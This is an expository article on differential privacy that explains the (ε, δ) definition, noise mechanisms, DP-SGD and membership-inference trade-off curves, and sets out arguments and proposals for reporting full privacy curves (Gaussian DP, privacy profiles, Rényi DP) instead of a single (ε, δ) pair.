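# Criticism of (ε, δ) as a summary of differential privacy, and proposals for fuller reporting

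## Differential privacy and the two numbers used to report it

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published statistic, or a trained machine-learning model, can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. Whoever runs the computation adds enough random noise that the result would look much the same with or without that person's record. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) set out the basic method, in which a trusted server holds the sensitive data, computes the true answer to a question, and returns that answer plus noise from a carefully chosen distribution. The US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Microsoft have since adopted differential privacy. Most researchers state the strength of the protection as two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), with smaller values meaning stronger protection. Critics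 argue that a single pair of these numbers can mislead, and several groups have proposed fuller reports to replace it.

Older methods of protecting data mostly consisted of removing names and other identifiers. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) lists some of the resulting privacy breaches. The *New York Times* identified people in search logs released by AOL, two computer scientists identified people in a Netflix dataset, and researchers found they could identify participants in genetic studies from published aggregate figures alone. The publishers could not foresee what else an attacker might know. The definition of differential privacy therefore makes no assumption about outside knowledge, which is why it is rather abstract.

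### What ε and δ bound

The definition concerns a randomised algorithm, which the literature calls a mechanism: it takes a dataset and produces an output, and the same dataset can produce different outputs on different runs. Take a dataset D and another, D′, that matches it except for one record. Researchers call D and D′ neighbouring datasets. A mechanism M satisfies ε-differential privacy, also known as pure differential privacy, if for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs

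P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. Because D and D′ can be swapped, one record also cannot lower a probability by more than a factor of e^ε.

Differential privacy limits only what an analyst can learn that depends on one person's record, so the analyst can still learn about people in general. A study showing that smoking causes cancer will change what an insurer believes about a particular smoker whether or not she took part.

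The unit of privacy is the choice of what counts as a record. It may be one training example, one household, or everything that one user ever contributed. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide by Google researchers, shows how much this choice matters. Suppose each user may contribute up to 20 examples, and a model has a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for a single example. The standard conversion to a guarantee for a whole user gives ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. This allows a factor of e^40, which is practically no protection, even though the guarantee for a single example looks excellent.

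Authors also define neighbouring datasets differently. Some add or remove one record, some blank it out, and some replace it with any other record. For a sum of values between −1 and 1, removing a record changes the total by at most 1, while replacing it can change the total by 2. A given ε is therefore roughly twice as strong a guarantee under the replacement rule as under the removal rule, so readers comparing two papers need to check which rule each one uses.

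The two-number version relaxes the inequality slightly. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours and all sets of outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The extra term, δ, is a small amount added to the multiplicative limit. Under pure differential privacy, an output that is impossible without someone's record must also be impossible with it. With δ = 10⁻⁵, such an output may occur with probability up to one in 100,000 when the record is included. Researchers call the version with δ above zero approximate differential privacy.

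### Adding noise, once and many times

The noise a mechanism needs depends on the sensitivity of the question, meaning the most that one record can change the true answer. A count has sensitivity 1, since adding a person raises it by one. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity, because one person's income has no upper limit, so analysts first clip each value to a fixed range.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and exponentially falling tails, and sets its scale to the sensitivity divided by ε. Shifting this distribution by the sensitivity changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the bound that pure differential privacy requires.

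The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and here the factor has no upper limit. Suppose the true count is 100 without a certain person and 101 with her, and that σ = 5. An output of 125 is 2.7 times as likely with her as without her. An output of 200 is more than 50 times as likely, and the ratio keeps growing as the output increases. No finite ε covers every output, but the ones it leaves out are so rare that a tiny δ can account for them.

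Analysts accept that complication because Gaussian noise can be much smaller when the output is a long list of numbers. Laplace noise scales with the sum of the changes one record can make to the list, whereas Gaussian noise scales with the straight-line (Euclidean) length of the change. If a record can move each of 10,000 numbers by 1, the sum is 10,000 and the length is 100. The classical formula for Gaussian noise, valid for ε below 1, sets the standard deviation to that length times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the square root is only about 4.8.

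Two properties let engineers build large systems from private mechanisms. First, computation on a private output cannot weaken its guarantee unless it uses the original data again. Second, under composition, when several mechanisms run on the same dataset, the combined release is still differentially private, but with worse parameters. The simplest rule adds the ε values and adds the δ values, so a hundred queries at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 10. Sharper theorems give a smaller total ε but a somewhat larger δ.

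Composition matters most in machine learning, where one training run consults the data thousands of times. The standard method is DP-SGD, a private form of stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it the form that people now use for deep networks. Each step goes as follows:

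1. Draw a random batch, including each of the N training examples with a small probability q.
2. For each example in the batch, compute the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a fixed bound C, shrink it to length C.
4. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
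5. Move the parameters a short way in the direction that this noisy average indicates, and start again.

Clipping ensures that no example contributes more than C to the sum, so the sum has a known sensitivity. The noise is proportional to that bound. Random batches also help privacy, because an example that is absent from a batch has no influence on that step. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which concerns verifiable private training on older graphics processors, still uses the same clipping rule and noise.

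A privacy accountant is software that tracks the total privacy guarantee across all those steps. The final ε depends heavily on the quality of the accounting. For a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues got ε ≈ 9.34 from the best general composition theorem of the time and ε ≈ 1.26 from their own accountant, which follows the distribution of the privacy loss in more detail. Both figures are upper bounds for the same run, so the lower one reflects tighter accounting rather than a safer model.

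They also mention that their proof assumes the algorithm draws each batch independently, but for efficiency they shuffled the data and split it into groups. The ε they calculated therefore strictly applies to a slightly different procedure from the one they ran.

### The attacker's test

The probabilities in the definition are easier to judge by imagining an attacker who sees the mechanism's output and has to decide whether a given record was in the data. This is a membership inference attack. The guarantee covers a very strong attacker. Abadi and colleagues allow her to know the training procedure, read every parameter of the model, and even control all the training data except that record.

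Two rates describe how well the attacker does. The false-positive rate (FPR) is how often she answers "in" when the record was not in the dataset. The true-positive rate (TPR) is how often she answers "in" when it was. Someone who ignores the output and guesses at random gets equal rates, so an attack is useful only to the extent that its TPR exceeds its FPR.

The link to ε and δ takes one step. Let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker answers "in". Then P[M(D) ∈ S] is her true-positive rate if D contains the record, P[M(D′) ∈ S] is her false-positive rate if D′ lacks it, and the definition becomes

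TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

At ε = 1 with a negligible δ, an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate can detect at most 2.7% of the records that are present. Applying the same inequality to the outputs on which the attacker answers "out", with the datasets swapped, gives a second upper bound, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR), which is tighter when the false-positive rate is high.

These ceilings follow from the pair alone, and a real mechanism may keep the attacker below them. Dong and colleagues use the trade-off curve to describe exactly what a mechanism allows. For each false-positive rate, the curve gives the lowest false-negative rate (the share of present records that the attacker misses) that any test can reach. One minus that value is the highest possible true-positive rate. A higher curve means a harder problem for the attacker, so a mechanism whose curve lies above another's at every point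 is more private.

For the Gaussian mechanism the curve has an exact formula. Measure the output in units of σ, and let μ be the sensitivity divided by σ. In the worst case the attacker sees one draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 if the record is absent and μ if it is present. Her best strategy is to choose a threshold and answer "in" whenever the draw exceeds it. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, which turns a probability back into a point on the scale; Φ(−1.645), for instance, is 0.05, so Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645. To keep her false-positive rate at a chosen level she must put the threshold at −Φ⁻¹(FPR). A draw with mean μ exceeds that threshold with probability

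highest TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

With μ = 1 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the sum inside the brackets is −0.645 and the highest true-positive rate is 26%. The table gives the result for other values.

| μ | highest TPR at FPR 0.1% | at FPR 1% | at FPR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 39% |
| 3 | 46% | 75% | 96% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically not private, since at μ = 3 an attacker can hold both the false positive and false negative rates to 7%. They also define Gaussian differential privacy, a guarantee whose only parameter is μ. Some critics of (ε, δ) now want authors to report this guarantee instead.

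The same information has another form, closer to the original definition. A mechanism rarely satisfies just one (ε, δ) pair. For each ε there is a smallest δ that makes the inequality true, and the function δ(ε) that lists them all is the privacy profile. For the Gaussian mechanism it is

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At μ = 1 this gives δ ≈ 0.13 for ε = 1, 0.0015 for ε = 3, and 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for ε = 5. All three pairs correctly describe the same mechanism with the same amount of noise.

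The profile and the trade-off curve are equivalent. At any false-positive rate, each pair on the profile gives an upper bound on the attacker's true-positive rate, and the lowest of these bounds is the exact limit. For μ = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the pair at ε = 1 gives a bound of 15% and the pair at ε = 2 gives 9.5%. The lowest bound, from a pair between them, is the 9.2% in the table.

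DP-SGD has no such simple formula, because it uses random batches and many steps, but current accountants compute its whole profile numerically. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, treat these calculations as exact up to rounding error, because researchers who attack the algorithm come very close to the computed limits. These researchers may choose the entire training set to make the attack easier.

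### How the pair became the convention

Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues added δ to the definition in *Our Data, Ourselves* (2006). The paper was mainly about how a group of people could generate noise jointly, so that nobody had to trust a central administrator. The earliest strong results on protecting answers with noise had used Gaussian noise and a somewhat different notion of privacy. To bring those results under the newer definition, the paper introduced "δ-approximate ε-indistinguishability", which is the (ε, δ) inequality under another name.

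Dwork and colleagues' argument for Gaussian noise shows what δ originally stood for. For a question with sensitivity 1, they found the noise value up to which the ratio of probabilities stays below e^ε, then required the probability of noise beyond that value to be at most δ. With ε at most 1, a noise variance of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² is enough. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that means a standard deviation of about 4.9. They wrote that Gaussian noise stays closer to zero and gives somewhat better accuracy for a given ε, but that exponentially distributed noise (the Laplace mechanism) permits δ = 0 and is more robust.

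Machine learning adopted the Gaussian mechanism for the dimension-related reasons described above, which requires a second number, δ. Researchers could not report a DP-SGD run with ε alone, since no finite ε holds when δ is zero, and they could not easily print the whole function relating ε to δ. So they fixed δ in advance and reported the smallest ε that their accountant could certify. Abadi and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that infinitely many (ε, δ) pairs fit a single use of the Gaussian mechanism. The rule for choosing δ determines which pair is reported.

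The usual rule is that δ should be well below one over the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues explain it with a worst case, a mechanism that, for each record in the data, has probability δ of producing an output that could not occur without that record. An attacker who sees such an output knows for certain that the record was in the data. With n records, the expected number of people identified this way is δn. In a dataset of a million records, that is ten people when δ = 10⁻⁵ and 0.01 when δ = 10⁻⁸. A mechanism that picks one person at random and publishes her full record is clearly not private, but it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record.

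Gomez and colleagues describe two conventions for applying the rule. One sets δ to 1/N^c, where N is the size of the dataset and c is greater than 1. The other makes δ "cryptographically small", meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of N. The first convention is looser and more common in machine learning, where, as Ponomareva and colleagues note, values of ε up to 10 are also common. Analysts normally keep ε below 1 for simple database statistics.

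The worst case behind the rule does not describe Gaussian noise, the mechanism that most people use. Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish catastrophic failure, in which the mechanism may release part or all of the dataset, from graceful failure, in which the limit at ε breaks but a looser limit at some larger ε still holds. Gaussian noise fails only gracefully, because there is a finite ε for every δ above zero, however small. The inequality with a single ε and a single δ allows both kinds of failure.

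## What a single (ε, δ) pair fails to say

A reader can calculate an upper bound on the attacker's true-positive rate from a published ε and δ alone. For Gaussian noise, this bound is usually far above the rate any attacker could achieve.

### The attack limit a pair implies

The definition gives two upper bounds on the true-positive rate, one from the outputs on which the attacker answers "in" and one from those on which she answers "out". Both apply, and no rate can exceed 1, so

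TPR ≤ min{1, e^ε · FPR + δ, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR − δ)}.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that the converse also holds. If every attacker is bound by these inequalities for all neighbouring datasets, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The best argument for the pair is that these limits apply to any attacker, whatever she knows and however much computing power she has, so the pair can overstate the danger but never understate it.

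The pair alone does not imply a lower ceiling on an attacker's true-positive rate, because one mechanism reaches the ceiling. Suppose a mechanism answers the question "Is Alice's record in the data?" With probability δ it gives the true answer and marks it as certain. Otherwise it gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one the rest of the time. At ε = 4.38 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the answer is true about 98.8% of the time. An attacker who believes it gets a true-positive rate of 98.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%, exactly what the formula allows. This mechanism is hardly private, but it has the same pair as a fairly respectable one.

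### A worked example

The respectable mechanism is Gaussian noise with μ = 1, where the noise has a standard deviation equal to the sensitivity. At δ = 10⁻⁵ its smallest valid ε is about 4.38, and e^4.38 is about 80. For an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1%, the pair gives

TPR ≤ 80 × 0.01 + 0.00001 ≈ 80%.

The exact formula for Gaussian noise gives a maximum true-positive rate of 9.2%. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the first bound exceeds 100%, so the second applies and gives 1 − (0.90/80) ≈ 99%. The exact maximum is 39%.

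| False-positive rate | TPR ceiling from (4.38, 10⁻⁵) | True maximum at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 80% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 99% | 39% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 84% |

An attacker who mistakes one outsider in a hundred for a member would miss more than nine in ten actual members, but a reader who has only the pair would conclude that the attacker might identify four in five. Gomez and colleagues found a similar gap for a real DP-SGD training run.

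### Where the slack comes from

On a graph of TPR against FPR, a pair's first bound is a straight line that starts at height δ and has slope e^ε. The true limit for Gaussian noise is a curve that touches this line at one point and lies below it everywhere else. At μ = 1, a draw of t is e^(t − 1/2) times as likely with the record as without it, and this ratio is also the slope of the curve at the point for an attacker whose threshold is t. The line for ε = 4.38 therefore touches the curve at t = 4.88. An attacker with that threshold has a false-positive rate of about one in two million and detects about one in 19,000 of the records that are present. The pair's other bound is the mirror image of the first and touches the curve where the attacker answers "in" almost every time. At all other points, both bounds are above the true limit.

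Dong and colleagues warned that keeping only the pairs with small δ loses information. In the example, the pair that gives the exact 9.2% at a false-positive rate of 1% is ε = 1.83 with δ = 0.03, which can't be reported under the usual rule that δ must be well below one over the number of records. The rule protects against the worst mechanisms, but for Gaussian noise it leads to reporting a pair that is exact only for attackers who almost never answer "in".

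In the table, the (ε, δ) pair overstates an attacker's success by a factor of more than two even at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. Attackers who need such low rates are arguably the ones to worry about. For example, someone who screens a million people for the few hundred in a medical dataset would get about 10,000 false alarms at a rate of 1%, so she needs a much lower rate.

Adding a second pair for the μ = 1 mechanism, at ε = 1 (δ = 0.127), lowers the ceiling on the true-positive rate from 80% to 15% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and from 99% to 40% at a false-positive rate of 10%.

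### Repeated releases

A single pair becomes less adequate when several mechanisms use the same data. Suppose an analyst runs a mechanism twice, and each run satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 1. Adding the parameters gives ε = 2 and δ = 0, which allows a true-positive rate of up to 90% at a false-positive rate of 25%. Kairouz and colleagues derived the exact limit for any number of repetitions. For two, the limit consists of the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 0.46), and the second pair lowers the maximum true-positive rate from 90% to 71%. No single pair describes the combined release exactly.

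The pair also has one advantage here, which is that an analyst can apply the theorem knowing only ε, δ and the number of repetitions, without knowing how the mechanisms work. Some mechanisms that satisfy the pair leak as much as the theorem allows, so she cannot get a better bound without knowing more about the ones she has.

Engineers usually know more about a mechanism's privacy than a single pair conveys, so reporting only the pair discards useful information. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, described the problem this creates when engineers combine mechanisms in stages. Each use of the sharper composition theorems gives a range of valid pairs. If the engineer keeps only one, she loses information, and if she keeps many, their number multiplies at the next stage. Dong and colleagues call keeping only one "premature summarization", a phrase they took from the statistician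 Susan Holmes.

*Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) examines a mechanism that satisfies two pairs at once, (0.3, 0) and (0.15, 0.02). It compares the exact limit after repeated use with the limit from composing each pair separately and applying both results. The two are close after three repetitions, but after 20 the separate calculation is much too pessimistic. The mechanism's designer should therefore combine the full guarantees first and choose a summary only at the end.

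### Why values of ε are hard to compare

ε depends on the choice of δ. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) lists ε for the μ = 1 mechanism as 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, 4.9 at 10⁻⁶, 5.3 at 10⁻⁷ and 5.8 at 10⁻⁸.

Such differences can arise in good faith. A team with 50,000 records might reasonably choose δ = 10⁻⁵, and one with 50 million might choose 10⁻⁸. If both use the μ = 1 mechanism, the second team reports the larger ε and appears to have protected people less. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* that an organisation can also pick a larger δ to announce a smaller ε.

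Ranking two mechanisms by ε can put them in the wrong order when their δ values differ. Gomez and colleagues converted common (ε, δ) pairs for the Gaussian mechanism into values of μ, where a smaller μ always means more privacy. The pair ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁹ corresponds to μ = 1.26, and the pair ε = 6, δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 1.31, so the mechanism with the larger ε is slightly more private. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker can detect at most 14.3% of members under the mechanism with ε = 8 and 15.5% under the one with ε = 6.

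A reader who knows that both mechanisms add Gaussian noise can solve for μ from each (ε, δ) pair, as Gomez and colleagues did, and use it to convert the pair to a different δ. This conversion isn't possible from the pair alone.

Comparisons between different kinds of noise go wrong even more easily. Terada and colleagues added either Laplace or Gaussian noise to the answer to a query with sensitivity 1, using a variance of 2 for both so that the answers were equally accurate on average. The Laplace mechanism would usually be reported as ε = 1 with δ = 0, and the Gaussian mechanism as ε = 4.49 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The Laplace mechanism looks far more private, but the curves that bound an attacker's success are much closer than these figures suggest, and they cross.

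| False-positive rate | Laplace, true maximum TPR | Gaussian, true maximum TPR | Gaussian, ceiling from its pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 89% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 17.4% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 99.0% |
| 25% | 63.2% | 51.3% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 76.0% | 99.4% |

Laplace noise protects better against attackers who keep their false-positive rate low, and Gaussian noise against those who accept a high one. Judged by the two (ε, δ) pairs, however, Laplace looks better in every row, because its pair is nearly exact and the Gaussian pair is very loose. At a false-positive rate of 25%, the Laplace pair (1, 0) allows a true-positive rate of 68%, against a true maximum of 63.2%, and in the other four rows it matches the true value. So a single pair, even a single ε, can describe some mechanisms well.

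### Catastrophic failure

A pair with δ above zero also doesn't show whether a mechanism can fail catastrophically. A mechanism can publish Alice's full record with probability δ, publish nothing otherwise, and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0, because her presence changes the probability of any outcome by at most δ.

In terms of error rates, catastrophic failure means that some attack has a false-positive rate of zero and a true-positive rate above zero. An (ε, δ) pair permits such an attack because, at a false-positive rate of zero, it only limits the true-positive rate to at most δ. With Gaussian noise, the true limit at that point is zero. Every output is possible with or without the record, so an attacker can become very confident but never certain. The Gaussian guarantee therefore rules out catastrophic failure, but converting it to an (ε, δ) pair loses this information.

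Mironov points out that if a guarantee fails only partly, a person can still plausibly deny that she was in the data, but a reader with only the (ε, δ) pair has to allow for her complete exposure.

Mironov shows that the common explanation of the pair, as pure differential privacy that holds "except with probability δ", is only partly right. For two particular datasets, one can construct a purely private mechanism that agrees with the real one except with probability δ. This construction does not extend to very large collections of datasets unless the guarantee becomes much weaker.

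A tiny δ makes complete exposure unlikely but still possible, and Mironov notes that other kinds of leakage remain. With Gaussian noise, a smaller δ also requires a larger ε, so the pair describes ordinary attacks less well.

### Mechanisms that share a pair

Two mechanisms can satisfy the same pair exactly and still protect people differently. Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024) studied this in DP-SGD in *Beyond the Calibration Point*. An engineer typically chooses a target pair, such as (8, 10⁻⁵), and looks for settings that meet it. If she enlarges the batches to fill her GPUs' memory, each example is used more often, so she adds noise until the privacy accountant returns the same ε. The two versions match at the target pair but can differ at every other point on their privacy profiles.

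Kaissis and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which of two such mechanisms is more private. They started from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s and that Dong and colleagues had applied to privacy. Mechanism A is at least as private as mechanism B, in Blackwell's sense, if any of these equivalent conditions holds:

- A's trade-off curve is nowhere below B's.
- A's privacy profile is nowhere above B's, so A needs no more δ than B at any ε.
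- Someone who has B's output, and no access to the data, could process it into an output with the same distribution as A's.

The last condition shows why the ordering is so strong. An attacker with B's output can convert it into A's, so she can do anything she could do with A's output. But the ordering is partial, because if the trade-off curves cross, as the Laplace and Gaussian curves do above, neither mechanism is at least as private as the other.

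Their Δ-divergence measures how far two mechanisms are from a clear ranking. Write f for the trade-off curve of a mechanism in use and g for that of a proposed replacement. The divergence from the first to the second is the smallest shift κ ≥ 0 for which

f(α + κ) − κ ≤ g(α) at every false-positive rate α.

The divergence is how far one must shift the curve f left and down until it lies nowhere above g. If the replacement is at least as private everywhere, the divergence is zero.

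The Δ-divergence also measures how much switching to the replacement can reduce an attacker's errors. An attacker who believes, before seeing the output, that the record is absent with probability π has an overall chance of error of π · FPR + (1 − π) · FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate. She picks the attack that minimizes this error. The Δ-divergence is the most that the switch can lower her minimum error, over all values of π. A divergence of 0.03 means that the switch could spare some attacker up to three mistakes in every hundred guesses. The maximum is 0.5, the divergence from a perfectly private mechanism to one that reveals everything. The divergence from a perfectly private mechanism to Gaussian noise with μ = 1 is 0.19.

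Kaissis and colleagues applied the measure to DP-SGD settings that all satisfied (8, 10⁻⁵). The baseline had a sampling rate of 1%, 500 steps and a noise multiplier (the σ of DP-SGD) of 0.54. The other runs had sampling rates from 4% to 90%, up to 1,500 steps and correspondingly more noise. The divergence from the baseline grew with the noise multiplier and reached about 0.12. The sampling rate affected it more than the number of steps did. Engineers recommend large batches (high sampling rates) and many steps for accurate private models, so the recommended settings were the more vulnerable ones.

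The runs with more noise leak more, but they also use each example more often. The difference in leakage likely arises because a pair with a tiny δ mainly constrains rare and very revealing outputs. A run with little noise and rare sampling produces relatively more such outputs, so if its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ matches that of a noisier run, its ordinary outputs must reveal less.

Kaissis and colleagues used reconstruction attacks, which try to recover a training example, to show what a divergence of 0.12 means in practice. Hayes and colleagues had already found that DP-SGD runs with the same (ε, δ) differed in how well they resisted these attacks. In the experiment by Kaissis and colleagues, every run satisfied (4, 10⁻⁵). As the divergence from the baseline rose from 0 to 0.12, the upper bound on the attack's success rose almost linearly, by 15% in total. Real attacks come very close to that bound.

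The experiments show that an engineer can noticeably weaken a model's protection without changing its reported ε and δ. Every run's results were still well within its guarantee, which at ε = 8 and a false-positive rate of 1% allows a true-positive rate of up to 99.97%. The figure of 0.12 is the largest across a wide range of settings, and it was measured against a baseline with very little noise.

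The ambiguity shrinks as training gets longer. Trade-off curves approach the Gaussian shape over many repetitions, and Gaussian curves never cross, so one mechanism eventually becomes more private than the other. Kaissis and colleagues proved that the remaining divergence, in the direction of the more private mechanism, falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps. They calculated a divergence of 0.0008 for two settings modelled on a large image-classification project, with 1.4 million and 3.4 million steps. Their method does not cover mechanisms that can fail catastrophically.

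### When a pair is all that researchers have

The criticism so far depends on being able to compute the full curve. Privacy accountants compute it for DP-SGD, but Gomez and colleagues list methods for which researchers have proved much less. Smooth sensitivity adjusts the noise to the actual dataset instead of the worst possible one. Propose-test-release first checks privately whether a dataset is well behaved and refuses to answer if it is not. The known proofs for both give pure or approximate differential privacy, and deriving a full curve remains an open problem.

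Readers also cannot convert a single (ε, δ) pair into a better summary. Gomez and colleagues proved that for every ε and every δ above zero, some mechanism satisfies the pair but has no finite μ. Mechanisms that can fail catastrophically are examples. For such mechanisms, Gomez and colleagues advise reporting the tightest provable guarantee, which is sometimes a single (ε, δ) pair.

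## Reporting a whole curve: Rényi bounds, privacy profiles and trade-off curves

For Gaussian noise and DP-SGD, researchers can compute far more than one (ε, δ) pair. They record the result as bounds on Rényi divergence, a privacy profile, or a trade-off curve. The profile and the trade-off curve keep nearly all the information about the worst case. Rényi bounds lose some of it but are much easier to add up.

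### Rényi differential privacy

Let P be the distribution of a mechanism's output when a record is in the data, and Q the distribution when it is not. For each output y, the ratio P(y)/Q(y) measures how strongly y points to the record's presence. Pure differential privacy caps this ratio everywhere, while Rényi differential privacy caps an average of it. For an order λ > 1, the Rényi divergence is

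D_λ(P‖Q) = ln E[(P(y)/Q(y))^λ] / (λ − 1),

where E is the average over outputs drawn from Q. Under Mironov's definition, a mechanism satisfies (λ, r)-Rényi differential privacy if this divergence is at most r for all neighbouring datasets, in both directions. A higher order gives more weight to rare and very revealing outputs. As λ grows without limit, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, and the guarantee becomes pure differential privacy with ε = r.

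A mechanism has a bound r at every order, so its full Rényi guarantee is a curve r(λ). For the Gaussian mechanism the curve is exactly λμ²/2. With μ = 1, the divergence is 1 at order 2 and 5 at order 10.

These bounds add under composition. When two mechanisms run independently on the same data, the ratio for both outputs together is the product of the separate ratios. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the divergences add at each order. The sum of the bounds remains valid if the analyst chooses the second mechanism after seeing the first output, as long as the second bound holds whatever that output was. An engineer who tracks r at a list of orders needs only one running total per order and can choose δ at the end.

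### One number for the whole Rényi curve

Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke reduced the curve to a single parameter, ρ, in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP (zero-concentrated differential privacy) if

D_λ(P‖Q) ≤ ρλ for every order λ > 1.

The bound is a straight line through the origin. The Gaussian mechanism meets it exactly, with ρ = μ²/2, so μ = 1 corresponds to ρ = 0.5.

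Because ρ adds up across queries, it works well as a budget. An organisation with a total of ρ = 0.5 can answer 100 queries at ρ = 0.005 each, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation ten times the sensitivity. Mechanisms with other kinds of noise can share the same budget. Any mechanism with pure ε-differential privacy satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε · tanh(ε/2), which is 0.46 at ε = 1. A Laplace query at ε = 1 and a Gaussian query at μ = 1 therefore use ρ = 0.96 in total. The US Census Bureau tracked its 2020 census privacy budget in ρ. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) uses ρ as its main measure and gives ε at a stated δ only as a secondary summary, because δ is a free choice in the conversion.

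A straight line fits DP-SGD badly. Take the training run from the first section, with a sampling rate of 1%, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps. At order 2, the divergence of one step is about 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, which would give ρ ≈ 0.03 for the whole run. But at very high orders, the ratio of divergence to order approaches 1/(2σ²) ≈ 0.031 for each step, the same as if every example were in every batch. The line has to lie above the curve at all orders, so the run's true ρ is about 312. Reporting only ρ therefore hides the whole benefit of random batches, which the Rényi curve still shows at low orders. Terada and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Buxin Su and colleagues that measures how much information such a summary loses.

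### Converting a Rényi bound into a pair

Suppose a mechanism satisfies (λ, r)-Rényi differential privacy. Mironov showed that for any set of outputs S,

P(S) ≤ (e^r · Q(S))^((λ−1)/λ).

If S is the set of outputs on which an attacker answers "in", this limits her true-positive rate. For the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1, order 3 gives r = 1.5. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker can then detect at most (4.48 × 0.01)^(2/3) ≈ 12.6% of members. The exact limit is 9.2%.

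To get an (ε, δ) pair, Mironov considers two cases. If e^r · Q(S) is at most δ^(λ/(λ−1)), the inequality gives P(S) ≤ δ. If it is larger, the inequality gives P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S), with

ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1).

One of the two cases always applies, so the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The engineer tries many orders and keeps the smallest ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ln(1/δ) is 11.5, and for μ = 1 the formula gives:

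- order 2: ε = 1 + 11.5 = 12.5
- order 5.8: ε = 2.9 + 2.4 = 5.3
- order 20: ε = 10 + 0.6 = 10.6

Order 5.8 is the best. For zCDP in general, the best order gives the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Terada and colleagues use a tighter conversion by Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, which takes the smallest value over all λ > 1 of

ρλ + ln(1 − 1/λ) − ln(λδ)/(λ − 1).

At ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the tighter conversion gives ε = 4.73. The true value for the Gaussian mechanism is 4.38, so both conversions overstate ε. The factor e^ε is 80 for the true value, 113 for the tighter conversion and 200 for the simpler one.

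### What the conversion loses

A Rényi divergence averages over all possible outputs, whereas an attacker gives one of two answers. Borja Balle and colleagues showed how to convert a bound r on the divergence into a limit on the attacker. The attacker computes the answer from the mechanism's output, and processing the output cannot increase the divergence. The answer is "in" with probability TPR when the person is in the data and with probability FPR when they are not. The divergence between these two distributions of answers must therefore be at most r in both directions, which limits the combinations of TPR and FPR that an attack can reach.

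Asoodeh and colleagues found the best (ε, δ) guarantee that follows from a Rényi bound at one order. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (Riess, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to bounds at all orders at once. It proves that no rule can do better than computing the limit at each order and keeping the strictest one at each false-positive rate. This holds because, for every point on the resulting limit, a simple form of randomised response satisfies all the Rényi bounds and reaches that point. Randomised response gives the true answer with a fixed probability and the false answer otherwise.

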